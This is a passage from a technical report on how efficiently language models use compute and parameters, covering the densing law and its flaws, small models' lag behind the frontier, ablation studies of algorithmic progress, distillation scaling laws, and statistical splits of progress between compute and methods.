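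Xiao and colleagues fit only the models that set a new density record, which makes the trend look smoother than it is. A running record can never fall, so a straight line will fit it well even if most new models are no denser than old ones. Choosing record-setting models also tends to select those whose density was overestimated. If measurement error typically moves a model's density by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the densest-looking of 29 equally good models will appear about twice as dense as it really is. This error accounts for at most one doubling out of five, and less if the models are really improving, because fewer of them then have a chance of setting each record.

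Contamination is harder to measure. If test questions, or exercises very like them, get into the training text, a model's score rises without the model becoming more capable in general. If a tenfold increase in size normally adds 20 points to a benchmark score, six points of contamination would double a model's apparent density. Xiao and colleagues tested only base models, which have not been through the later training on instructions and answers, because that training may include material similar to the tests. But they acknowledge that many developers now mix such material into pretraining, and they leave the problem to future work. Contamination would bias the doubling time if it is greater in newer models than in older ones. This is likely, because developers have had longer to collect material resembling these five benchmarks.

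Density also leaves out any larger model that helped to train the smaller one. Gemma-2-9B, one of the two densest models, was distilled from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. But when Xiao and colleagues compared five distilled or trimmed models with their larger originals, only Gemma-2-9B was denser. They suspect that the other four had too little training. The comparison also doesn't detect any benefit from training on text that larger models generated.

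The trend remains despite these problems. Small models from many developers have overtaken much larger ones from a year or two earlier on many tests. But the 11-fold yearly factor combines better methods with overtraining, help from teacher models and some benchmark tuning, so it overestimates how fast methods alone reduce the size needed. The measure will also stop working for the best models, because a good enough model can beat a reference model of any size trained on one trillion tokens, which leaves its effective size undefined.

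### Why facts take up room

The densing law may not apply to factual knowledge at all. Li also used his questions about obscure facts to test whether models of a given size have come to know more over time. He took 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ N + β₂ × months

β₂ is the monthly improvement at a fixed size. In this fit, doubling the parameters adds about 4.5 percentage points. If density doubled every 3.5 months, a model of unchanged size should gain that much in the same time, which is 0.0129 a month, or 15 points a year. The measured gain was 0.0013 a month, or 1.6 points a year, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. We can't tell it apart from zero, and it is far below the densing law's prediction. Slow progress is still possible. The top of the interval corresponds to a density for facts that doubles every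 14 months.

Li has said that an AI agent produced the paper and its code in about four days, and that nobody reviewed it before he posted it. This makes the independent check in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* important. Unlike the size estimates for closed models, the flat trend held in every test. The monthly change stayed within 0.004 of zero after adjusting for the developer or the model family, and after dropping the models Li had used to grade the questions' difficulty. More frequent refusals by newer models could hide an improvement under Li's current scoring, but there was still no clear gain when wrong answers lost points, which favours models that refuse.

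Li calls this a falsification of the densing law, which goes too far. Xiao and colleagues never tested the recall of obscure facts, and Li's own comparison shows large gains on other benchmarks at a fixed size:

| Benchmark | What it mostly tests | Open-weight models | Points gained per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | difficult science problems | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | academic knowledge and reasoning | 25 | 0.82 |
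| MMLU | academic knowledge | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's questions | obscure facts | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |

Models of a fixed size improved faster on benchmarks that depend more on reasoning. Except for Li's, the scores come from the developers, who choose which results to publish, and ten models are too few to say much about SimpleQA. MMLU's rate is probably low partly because the best models are close to its ceiling. Still, these problems can't explain a gap of 20-fold or more between GPQA Diamond and the factual tests.

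Reasoning can take up less room in a model than facts. For example, a table of the sums of all pairs of six-digit numbers would have about a trillion entries, but the rule for carrying digits fits in a few lines. A model that learns the rule doesn't need the table, and better training can help a small model learn it. Obscure founding years follow no such rule, so a model must store each one separately, in about nine bits.

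This limits how long the densing law can hold for any broad test. If the required size shrinks 11-fold a year, a capability that needed 100 billion parameters in 2024 would need about 600,000 in 2029. Even at four bits per parameter, the highest estimate, such a model could store only about 300 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel. A model that small could not answer questions across all the subjects in MMLU, however well it was trained.

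Storage limits alone do not explain why recall has stayed flat. At two bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could in principle hold more than a billion founding years, but in practice models learn a fact only after training on it many times. For a subset of 78 questions, Li found a correlation of 0.77 between the number of views an entity's English Wikipedia page gets and the number of models that answered correctly, probably because popular subjects appear more often in training text. Developers could raise recall at a fixed size by repeating rare facts more often, but they have little reason to do so when the same training could improve coding or mathematics. Some may also filter out obscure material.

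Reasoning before answering doesn't supply missing facts either. Across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, it raised accuracy on Li's questions by an average of 2.3 points. Most of the gain was on questions of medium difficulty, and there was none on the most obscure questions.

On reasoning tests, by contrast, small models caught up partly by writing long answers, so their parameter counts understate the compute needed to run them. A model with 8 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens uses about as much compute as one with 80 billion that writes 1,000. Xiao and colleagues suggest eventually defining density by comparing the compute used to answer instead of the number of parameters.

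### What search tools change

A model with a search tool can look up a museum's founding year instead of storing it. The information still takes up space, but on a disk, which is far cheaper than an AI chip's memory. If a test measures the whole system, the model size needed for factual questions can fall much as it does for reasoning. Li's test deliberately excludes search. No model scores above about 28% on the most obscure questions, which Li takes as a sign that the models were not secretly using search.

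Search can partly substitute for knowledge stored in a model. It works when the model can identify a missing fact, write a suitable query and judge the results. It helps less when the model would not search for the useful fact, such as a link between a symptom and a rare disease. Small models with search should therefore come close to large ones on questions with a definite answer, but stay further behind on work that depends on broad background knowledge.

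### How far small models trail the frontier

The time small models take to match the frontier is a more practical measure than density. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on one top gaming graphics card, which then cost under $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored one point higher on both that test and the Artificial Analysis index.

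This lag is about what the densing law predicts. Erdil estimates that GPT-4o has 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 400 billion, while the largest models on Epoch AI's list have about 33 billion. Shrinking the two frontier models to that size takes 2.6 and 3.6 halvings, or 9 to 13 months at 3.5 months per halving. If the frontier models were five times larger than Erdil estimates, the law would predict a lag of 17 to 21 months, and small models would have caught up faster than predicted.

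*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, instead measured how long open-weight models of any size took to match closed ones. It divided the history of language models into three eras, ran a different set of benchmarks for each, and compared open-weight models with the closed model that began the era. For reasoning models, the gap was 8.5 months, from o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated DeepSeek R1 in May 2025. For models that carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

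Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. This conclusion rests on three eras that they defined in hindsight, and it depends on which model they start from. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the time fell by less than a third between the last two eras. They also count from public release, but note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before it came out and estimate a delay of 114 days for Claude Fable 5. Open-weight developers are therefore further behind the leading companies' in-house models than the release dates suggest.

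The open-weight lag is also weak evidence about the size a capability requires, because open-weight models have been growing. Kimi K3, for example, is far too large for a gaming card. A short open-weight lag means that anyone who can afford a cluster of AI chips will soon have access to a capability. The lag on a single card indicates when it reaches ordinary users.

### How much of the lag is distillation or benchmark tuning

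Epoch AI's data allow a rough check on the effect of distillation. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, from September 2024, scored 47% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a version of the same size, trained on outputs from its own 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1. The distilled version scored 62%, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-mini had four months earlier. Six weeks later, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, whose performance the company credits mainly to reinforcement learning, scored 59%. Apparently, distillation brought this level of reasoning to small models only a little sooner than they would have reached it without distillation. QwQ-32B is weak evidence for this, because Alibaba has not disclosed all of its training data, which may include text from stronger models.

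Cloutier and colleagues also name distillation as one way that followers catch up, but do not estimate how much it contributes. A developer who depends on distillation can't catch up until the stronger model is available to query. The lag could lengthen if leading companies restricted access to their models' outputs.

Benchmark tuning probably makes the lags look somewhat shorter than they are in real use. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests. The choice of test can also change the lag considerably. In August 2025, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, level with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released ten months earlier. On MMLU-Pro, which requires more stored knowledge, it scored 52%, close to Claude 2.1, which was then more than 20 months old. Tuning could explain this difference, but it could also be that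 4 billion parameters are enough for the reasoning but too few to store the knowledge.

Cloutier and colleagues found a similar gap between scores and everyday use. Kimi K3 came out about a month after Claude Fable 5 and scored higher on the benchmarks they chose, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their own work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's software around the model and partly to the limits of public benchmarks, since developers can raise their scores by building training exercises that closely resemble the test.

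## Controlled experiments on efficiency and distillation

A controlled experiment can separate the effects of training text, architecture and compute, which usually change together between released models. Researchers train two models that differ in only one respect and compare their losses. They usually express the result as a gain, the factor by which the new method cuts the compute needed to reach the same loss.

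### Removing one innovation at a time

Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT looked for the inventions behind that gain. They ran ablations on a small modern language model with 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component at a time for an older alternative and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Models at that loss are very weak, since it corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.5% for the right token.

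| Modern choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, a rule for updating parameters | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.87 (1.67 in a later revision) |
| Rescaling signals before each layer's main computation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler rescaling formula | The standard formula | 1.09 |
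| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

None of these changes halves the compute. The papers that introduced such methods generally report larger gains than later comparisons find, as we would expect if the new method was tuned more carefully than the old one.

The gains also don't simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four of the changes together, they expected the model to need 3.43 times as much compute, but their fitted curves gave only 1.33. They compare the problem to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Testing parts one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed. The size of this effect is uncertain, because comparing individual training curves instead of the fits gives a factor of 2.7, much closer to the expected 3.43.

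For changes that are hard to test in such small models, they used published estimates. They credited mixture-of-experts designs with at most a twofold gain. Inefficient tokenization can add 68% to training costs, but they left this out of their totals because the evidence was thin. In total, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. The estimate they were trying to explain was more than 200 times larger.

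### Two loss curves with different slopes

The missing gains might appear only in larger models. To check, Gundlach and colleagues trained a series of models with two architectures. The LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. The Transformer, which replaced it, can look back directly at every earlier token in the passage. After subtracting 1.9 for the loss that no model can avoid, they fitted a power law to the best results at each amount of compute C:

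LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

On a chart with logarithmic axes, these are straight lines with different slopes. The Transformer's line is steeper, so the proportion of compute it saves grows with scale, whereas equal slopes would keep it constant. The compute needed to reach four different losses shows this growth.

| Loss | LSTM compute (FLOP) | Transformer compute (FLOP) | Gain |
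|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 8.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 4.4 | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 25 |
| 3.5 | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ | 160 |
| 3.0 | 1.8 × 10²³ | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 750 |

Only the first two rows are near the range of the experiments, and all the figures are approximate because the constants are rounded. The paper itself reports gains of 6.28 at a loss of 5.3 and 26 at a loss of 4.4, and a revision raises the first to 7.9. The gain is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in C therefore makes the Transformer's advantage about 1.9 times as large, without any new invention.

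When two methods scale differently, the efficiency gain also depends on which one's compute budget is held fixed. A Transformer can match the loss of an LSTM trained with 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP using 1/750 of the compute. But an LSTM would need about 10,000 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

Switching from Kaplan's ratio of parameters to data to Hoffmann's also gave a larger efficiency gain at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues use the scaling-law formula to calculate this gain from the compute a well-balanced run needs to match a badly balanced one. With the original constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, the gain is 1.2 times at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4 times at 10²² and 9.4 times at 2 × 10²³. The last figure falls to about 4.8 with the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues.

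Together, these pieces account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 in the paper's original calculation, within about a factor of three of the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The revised total is 3,360. Extending the original calculation to 2025 and a budget of 2 × 10²³ FLOP gives a total of 21,400. Of this, the move from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 846 and the better balance nearly 10, which leaves a factor of between two and three for everything else. The budget follows a trend across notable models. Grok 3 probably used more than 2,000 times as much compute, so the same curves would give a larger total for the biggest runs.

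Most of this gain appeared only in large training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from August 2026, points out that the 21,400-fold gain shrinks to 155-fold if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout. A small laboratory that never increased its budget would have seen far less progress than frontier companies.

The apparent rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, trained with unchanged methods, appear to gain 63% in algorithmic efficiency a year when measured against LSTMs. The annual improvement is zero when they are measured against ordinary Transformers, if mixture-of-experts designs are assumed to give a constant twofold gain.

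### What the small experiments leave uncertain

The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the headline results extrapolate its curve by about six orders of magnitude, so a small error in a slope has a large effect. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. Holding the fitted coefficient fixed instead gave a range of 17 to 2.16 million, although this also changes the losses they measured.

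The slope could be wrong if one design was tuned better than the other. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but hardly any time on LSTMs since 2017. The recommended LSTM recipe randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and removing this step lowered the best loss from 6.5 to 5.9. If other settings become worse for LSTMs as they grow, part of the difference in slope comes from poor tuning. The experiments also used passages of only 128 tokens, so they could miss the benefit of methods that help models use long texts.

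Even the changes that the paper treats as independent of scale may depend on it slightly. The Transformer with older components has a fitted exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern one. The paper calls these nearly identical, but over seven orders of magnitude of compute the difference would double the efficiency gain. Mixture-of-experts designs are a more important exception. Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The sizes differ, but in both studies the advantage over ordinary designs keeps growing with compute.

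These doubts weaken the exact totals more than the basic finding. The Transformer's advantage grew about fourfold between two losses near the experimental range, without any long extrapolation. The evidence is also fairly consistent that most other architectural changes have small effects. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses the same paper to estimate that improvements in the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, total perhaps tenfold.

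All of this concerns pretraining, and nobody has measured a comparable curve for the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Forethought suspects reinforcement learning also depends strongly on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce the success, and very small models rarely do.

### Better text compared with better models

Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training text, because a model's loss on one collection of text can't be compared directly with its loss on another. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, avoided this problem by scoring models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained models using combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2.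 The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users recommended, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier to pick useful text.

At the largest budget, the newest text improved efficiency 12-fold and the newest recipe improved it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han conclude that the two gains are mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each explains 88% of the variation in scores. Their compute figures suggest more overlap, since independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold, but the newest text and recipe together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. As in the ablations, combining separately measured improvements overstates the total.

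The 12-fold figure may not hold for frontier models. Careful text selection helps small models more because they have little capacity to spare for poor text. A large model trained on a very large amount of text may gain more from extra variety than from strict filtering, which forces the developer to repeat the same passages. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until using all the text was best. The results also depend on the benchmark. The Pile, which contains many scientific papers and much computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText on these tests, which are mostly in everyday English.

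Better recipes may also have contributed more than their 3.7-fold gain implies. Patel and Han think the recipes were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, by preventing numerical failures and fitting the work onto thousands of chips. If a run would have crashed without them, their efficiency gain has no finite value. Both experiments suggest that a single factor for "algorithmic progress" combines improvements that scale very differently. Epoch AI similarly suggests that better data may account for most of the progress usually credited to algorithms.

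### How distillation works

Distillation also improves a model through its training signal, but another model supplies that signal. The most detailed form uses soft targets. Suppose the training text reads "she poured the coffee into a mug". In ordinary training, the right answer after "a" is "mug", and every other word counts as equally wrong. A teacher might instead give "cup" a probability of 60%, "mug" 30% and "glass" 5%, with the rest spread over other words. The student learns to match the whole distribution, by minimising

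−Σ p_T(a) × ln p_S(a)

where p_T(a) and p_S(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token a, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. From one sentence, the student learns that "cup" and "mug" are both good answers and that "glass" is a poor but possible one. It would otherwise have to infer this from many sentences. Developers often combine this loss with the ordinary one. Researchers still disagree about why distillation works, and some think that it mainly removes noise from the training signal.

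Soft targets require access to the teacher's probabilities, but sequence-level distillation requires only its text. The teacher answers a large set of prompts, and the student trains on the answers as if people had written them. Each token carries less information, because the student trains only on the token the teacher chose. But the method works through an ordinary paid API, even if the two models split text into tokens differently. The developer can also discard wrong answers before training.

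Distilling reasoning traces is a version of this in which the text includes the teacher's intermediate steps. A full derivation shows the student a method it can use on other problems, which it could hardly learn from a bare answer such as "42". DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model got its reasoning ability this way. Training on the steps may also help the student keep its general knowledge. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment with a student made by removing half of its teacher's parameters, which left it scoring 40.3% on MMLU. Further training on a specialised task with the teacher's reasoning restored some of the lost general knowledge, while training on the final labels alone removed more of it as the amount of data grew.

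### When distillation beats ordinary training

Distillation has become common in pretraining the best small models, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). Whether it saves compute depends on whether a trained teacher already exists. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues tested this in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), using soft targets, models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and up to 512 billion tokens. They trained many combinations of teacher and student, including some in which the teacher was smaller than the student, and fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss to within about 1%.

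When the teacher's compute was not counted and the amount of text was modest, distillation produced better students than ordinary training. With longer training, ordinary training eventually did at least as well. Given enough text, a student can learn everything its size allows from the text alone, while a distilled student still depends on having the right teacher. Larger students need more text before ordinary training catches up.

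When the compute budget also had to cover the teacher's training, ordinary training always gave the better student. Busbridge and colleagues note that this is expected, because otherwise training toward a goal indirectly would work better than training toward it directly with the same compute. So distillation saves compute only if the teacher already exists, or if the developer will also use the teacher for something else, such as serving customers or training other students.

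The total compute has three parts, which a simplified version of their formula shows:

C ≈ 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens used to train them. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to run the teacher over the student's training text to get its predictions, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher.

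Suppose a developer uses Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, to teach a student with 7 billion parameters on one trillion tokens. For each way of counting the student's compute, the table compares the student with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model that uses the same total. The losses come from the corrected scaling law.

| Costs included | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens for an ordinary model | Loss of the ordinary model |
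|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 4.2 × 10²² | 1.0 trillion | 2.084 |
| Student's training and teacher's predictions | 1.8 × 10²³ | 4.3 trillion | 2.048 |
| Student's and teacher's training | 6.3 × 10²³ | 15 trillion | 2.030 |
| All three | 7.7 × 10²³ | 18 trillion | 2.028 |

If only the compute for training the student counts, distillation is worthwhile once it brings the student's loss below 2.084. If the compute for running an existing teacher also counts, the loss has to fall below 2.048. Running Chinchilla over the text takes more than three times as much compute as training the student. If the compute for training the teacher is included too, the loss has to fall below 2.028, and the findings of Busbridge and colleagues imply that it can't.

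Sharing a teacher among students reduces the total compute per student. If ten such students learn from the same text, the developer can store the teacher's predictions and use them ten times. Each student's share of the total is then about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, less than the compute needed to run an existing teacher for one student alone. If the developer must train a teacher for a single student, the best one is usually only slightly larger than the student, because running a large teacher takes too much compute.

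The usual accounting counts only the student's own training, which is just an 18th of the total compute in the Chinchilla example. The gap is much wider with reasoning traces. A million traces of 10,000 tokens each contain 10 billion tokens. A teacher with 70 billion active parameters needs about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to generate them, and a student with 7 billion parameters needs another 4.2 × 10²⁰ to train on them. The total is about 0.3% of Chinchilla's training compute. The student must already be pretrained, but a follower with a good base model can acquire a skill with a tiny fraction of the compute the leader used to develop it.

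There is less evidence on whether such follow-up distillation needs less compute than other training after pretraining. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies this question, but compares methods after they have changed the student's predictions by the same amount. Some methods need more compute than others to produce that change, so the comparison doesn't show which is the most efficient.

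### Why a stronger teacher can make a worse student

Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher improves the student only up to a point, after which the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. A better teacher makes better predictions, but they are harder to copy, and in every case the mismatch between teacher and student grew as the teacher improved. The student gets worse once the extra copying error outweighs the benefit of better predictions.

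In these experiments, the teacher's size and amount of training affected the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss. A small teacher trained for a long time can therefore be as hard to learn from as a large one trained briefly.

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tested 24 teachers on a student with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens. Their results partly support this rule. Three teachers of different sizes but nearly equal loss improved the student's fit to the kind of text used in training by nearly the same amount, 3.0% to 3.3%. On other kinds of text, however, the improvements ranged from 5.4% to 7.6%, and the smallest of the three teachers produced the largest. A law based only on loss on familiar text may therefore miss part of what distillation transfers.

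Lu and Liu also found a capacity gap on benchmarks. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one with 1.7 billion parameters raised the student's accuracy by 4.3%, the one with 3.8 billion by 3.5%, and the one with 8 billion by 2.8%. These are relative gains on a baseline of about 40%, so the best and worst differ by only about 0.6 percentage points. For each teacher, they chose the best of six ways to mix the two losses, which makes small differences less reliable.

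*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) cites earlier studies of distillation from reasoning traces in which the strongest teacher did not always produce the best student. It also questions whether the usual tests show how much this matters in practice. Developers may lose little by picking a somewhat weaker teacher, but they can't assume that a new frontier model will produce better small models than its predecessor did.

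Surprisingly, teachers weaker than the student can also help. In Lu and Liu's experiments, a teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, raised the student's accuracy by 1.3%, as long as most of the training signal came from the text. A teacher with the same size and training as the student raised it by 1.5%. This complicates the rule that distillation can't advance the frontier, since a company could use last year's best model to help train a larger one.

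Distillation's advantage mostly disappears when the teacher's compute is included. An ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 80 billion tokens instead of 50 billion used 60% more compute and scored 41.9%, about the same as the best distilled student. That student's teacher, a model of the same size, had used six times the student's compute and scored 43.2%. A company with plenty of fresh text would usually do better to train on more of it. One that has run out can't do that, so a modest gain from an older model may be worth the compute.

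## Statistical estimates of the shares of compute and algorithms

Experiments can hold compute fixed while changing the method, but nobody has run them at the scale of frontier models. Estimates for larger models therefore come from statistical analysis of released models. Compute grew over the same years that methods improved, so their effects are hard to separate.

### Two trends that rose together

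Suppose every developer used four times as much training compute each year, and the best score on some index rose by 10 points a year. The rise could come from compute, better methods or any mixture of the two. Data from more such models wouldn't separate the two causes, because a model's release date would still determine its compute. Now suppose one developer releases a model trained with the compute that was normal two years earlier, and it scores 8 points more than the models of that time. Two years of better methods must have added those 8 points, or 4 a year, so compute accounts for the other 6 points a year.

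The estimates depend on models trained with unusual amounts of compute or data for their year, and these are scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu, who developed this kind of analysis for image recognition, say in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* that more such models would help substantially. Training some now would only partly fix the problem. Techniques designed for large models often do worse than older ones at small scale, so the results would make compute look more important than it is.

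Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that models off the compute trend can also mislead. Developers who use more compute than others at the same date may also have better or worse methods. If their methods are better, a regression attributes part of the benefit to compute and underestimates progress in methods. If they are using compute to make up for weak methods, the regression overestimates that progress.

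In a simple linear version of the problem, let g be the true yearly growth in the logarithm of efficiency and h the yearly growth in the logarithm of compute. Let ρ be the rise in log efficiency per unit of log compute among models of the same date. A regression on compute and date then estimates

ĝ = (g − ρh)/(1 + ρ)

Suppose efficiency really improves threefold a year and compute grows fourfold. If developers with ten times the usual compute have methods 1.6 times as efficient as usual (ρ = 0.2), the regression gives an efficiency gain of twofold a year. If their methods are only 0.63 times as efficient (ρ = −0.2), it gives 5.6-fold. The two estimates differ by almost a factor of three, even though the correlation between compute and efficiency is weak in both cases.

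### Adding time to the scaling law

Ho and colleagues built the best-known estimate from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, before the first reasoning models. The models' losses came from three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. Ho and colleagues added two terms to the scaling law that shrink with the calendar year Y:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

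Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b describe how fast the penalties for limited size and limited data shrink when N and D stay the same. The formula omits E, the loss that no model can avoid, because the data were too poor to estimate it. Including it made little difference to the result.

Doubling the parameters multiplies the first penalty by 2^(−α). Better methods achieve the same reduction after a time T_N = (α/a) ln 2, which is therefore the doubling time of effective parameters. The doubling time of effective data is T_D = (β/b) ln 2. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the growth rates add:

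1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out each model in turn and predicting its loss. Their preferred version gives a doubling time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or a 2.7-fold gain a year (1.8 to 6.3). When they pooled the ten best versions, the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months, or gains of 256-fold to 1.6-fold a year. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, because these ten versions predicted the left-out models about equally well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) quotes a gain of 2- to 6-fold a year, which is close to the narrower interval.

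Extrapolating the trend over the nine years from 2014 gives the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues later tried to explain. Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain that large between any two models. Observing one would require an early model trained with an enormous amount of compute, and probably nobody trained one.

The formula also makes it hard to detect gains that grow with scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7, assuming that it lowers the loss by the same percentage at every size. Gundlach and colleagues let the Transformer's slope differ from that of the earlier design and extrapolated a gain of 846-fold. Ho and colleagues also tested versions of the formula with changing exponents, which predicted nearly as well as their preferred version, so we can't tell from their data which assumption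 is right.

### How Shapley shares divide the credit

A yearly rate doesn't measure how much each cause contributed to past improvement. These contributions are hard to separate because the benefit of better methods depends on how much compute is used with them. Shapley values, from game theory, account for this by averaging each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added.

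The following made-up example uses perplexity, a measure of error equal to e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| | Old methods | New methods |
|---|---|---|
| Old compute | 100 | 70 |
| New compute | 40 | 20 |

The total improvement is 80 points. If compute is counted first, it contributes 60 points and methods contribute the other 20. If methods are counted first, they contribute 30 points and compute contributes the other 50. Averaged over the two orders, compute contributes 55 points and methods contribute 25, so their Shapley shares are 69% and 31%.

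Researchers usually observe only the top left and bottom right cells of such a table. The other two values come from the fitted formula, so any mistake in separating compute from methods carries over into the shares.

Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement to larger models and more data, and 5% to 40% to better methods. The share depends on which two models they compare. Methods account for 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but only 7% of the improvement from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3. Developers were increasing compute much faster in the later period, which lowers the share due to methods even if methods improved just as quickly.

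These shares are a poor basis for forecasts because each depends on how fast both compute and efficiency grow. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, efficiency provides 44% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If compute growth slowed to 1.5-fold, that share would rise to 73% even though efficiency was growing no faster.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) applies Shapley values to a different quantity, the proportion of the differences between models' scores that a regression explains (R²). The regression covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and predicts each model's MMLU-Pro score from its compute, release period and developer. Compute explains 32% of the differences, and progress shared across the industry explains between 3% and 10%, depending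 on which models the regression includes.

Shared progress was still rapid, cutting the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold from the first period to the last, or about 3.5-fold a year measured between their midpoints. It explains few of the differences because compute varied far more, with models at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th.

Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but this result depends on a doubtful estimate that GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, the model they compare it with. Llama 2 70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 60 times Epoch AI's estimate. With Epoch AI's figure, compute would account for only half as much of the rise in log-odds. An overestimate would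 also explain why GPT-4.5 looks inefficient for an OpenAI model in their results. However, Epoch AI inferred its figure from benchmark scores, so that figure is not an independent check.

The split may be more even for professional work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how much faster people completed consulting, data analysis and management tasks with newer models. It attributes 56% of the reduction in time to compute and 44% to algorithms. The compute share comes from comparing task times with training compute alone, so if models with more compute also had better methods, that share includes some of the effect of those methods.

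### Measuring the effect of compute first

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to avoid the identification problem by estimating the effect of compute from models built with the same methods. It relates a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

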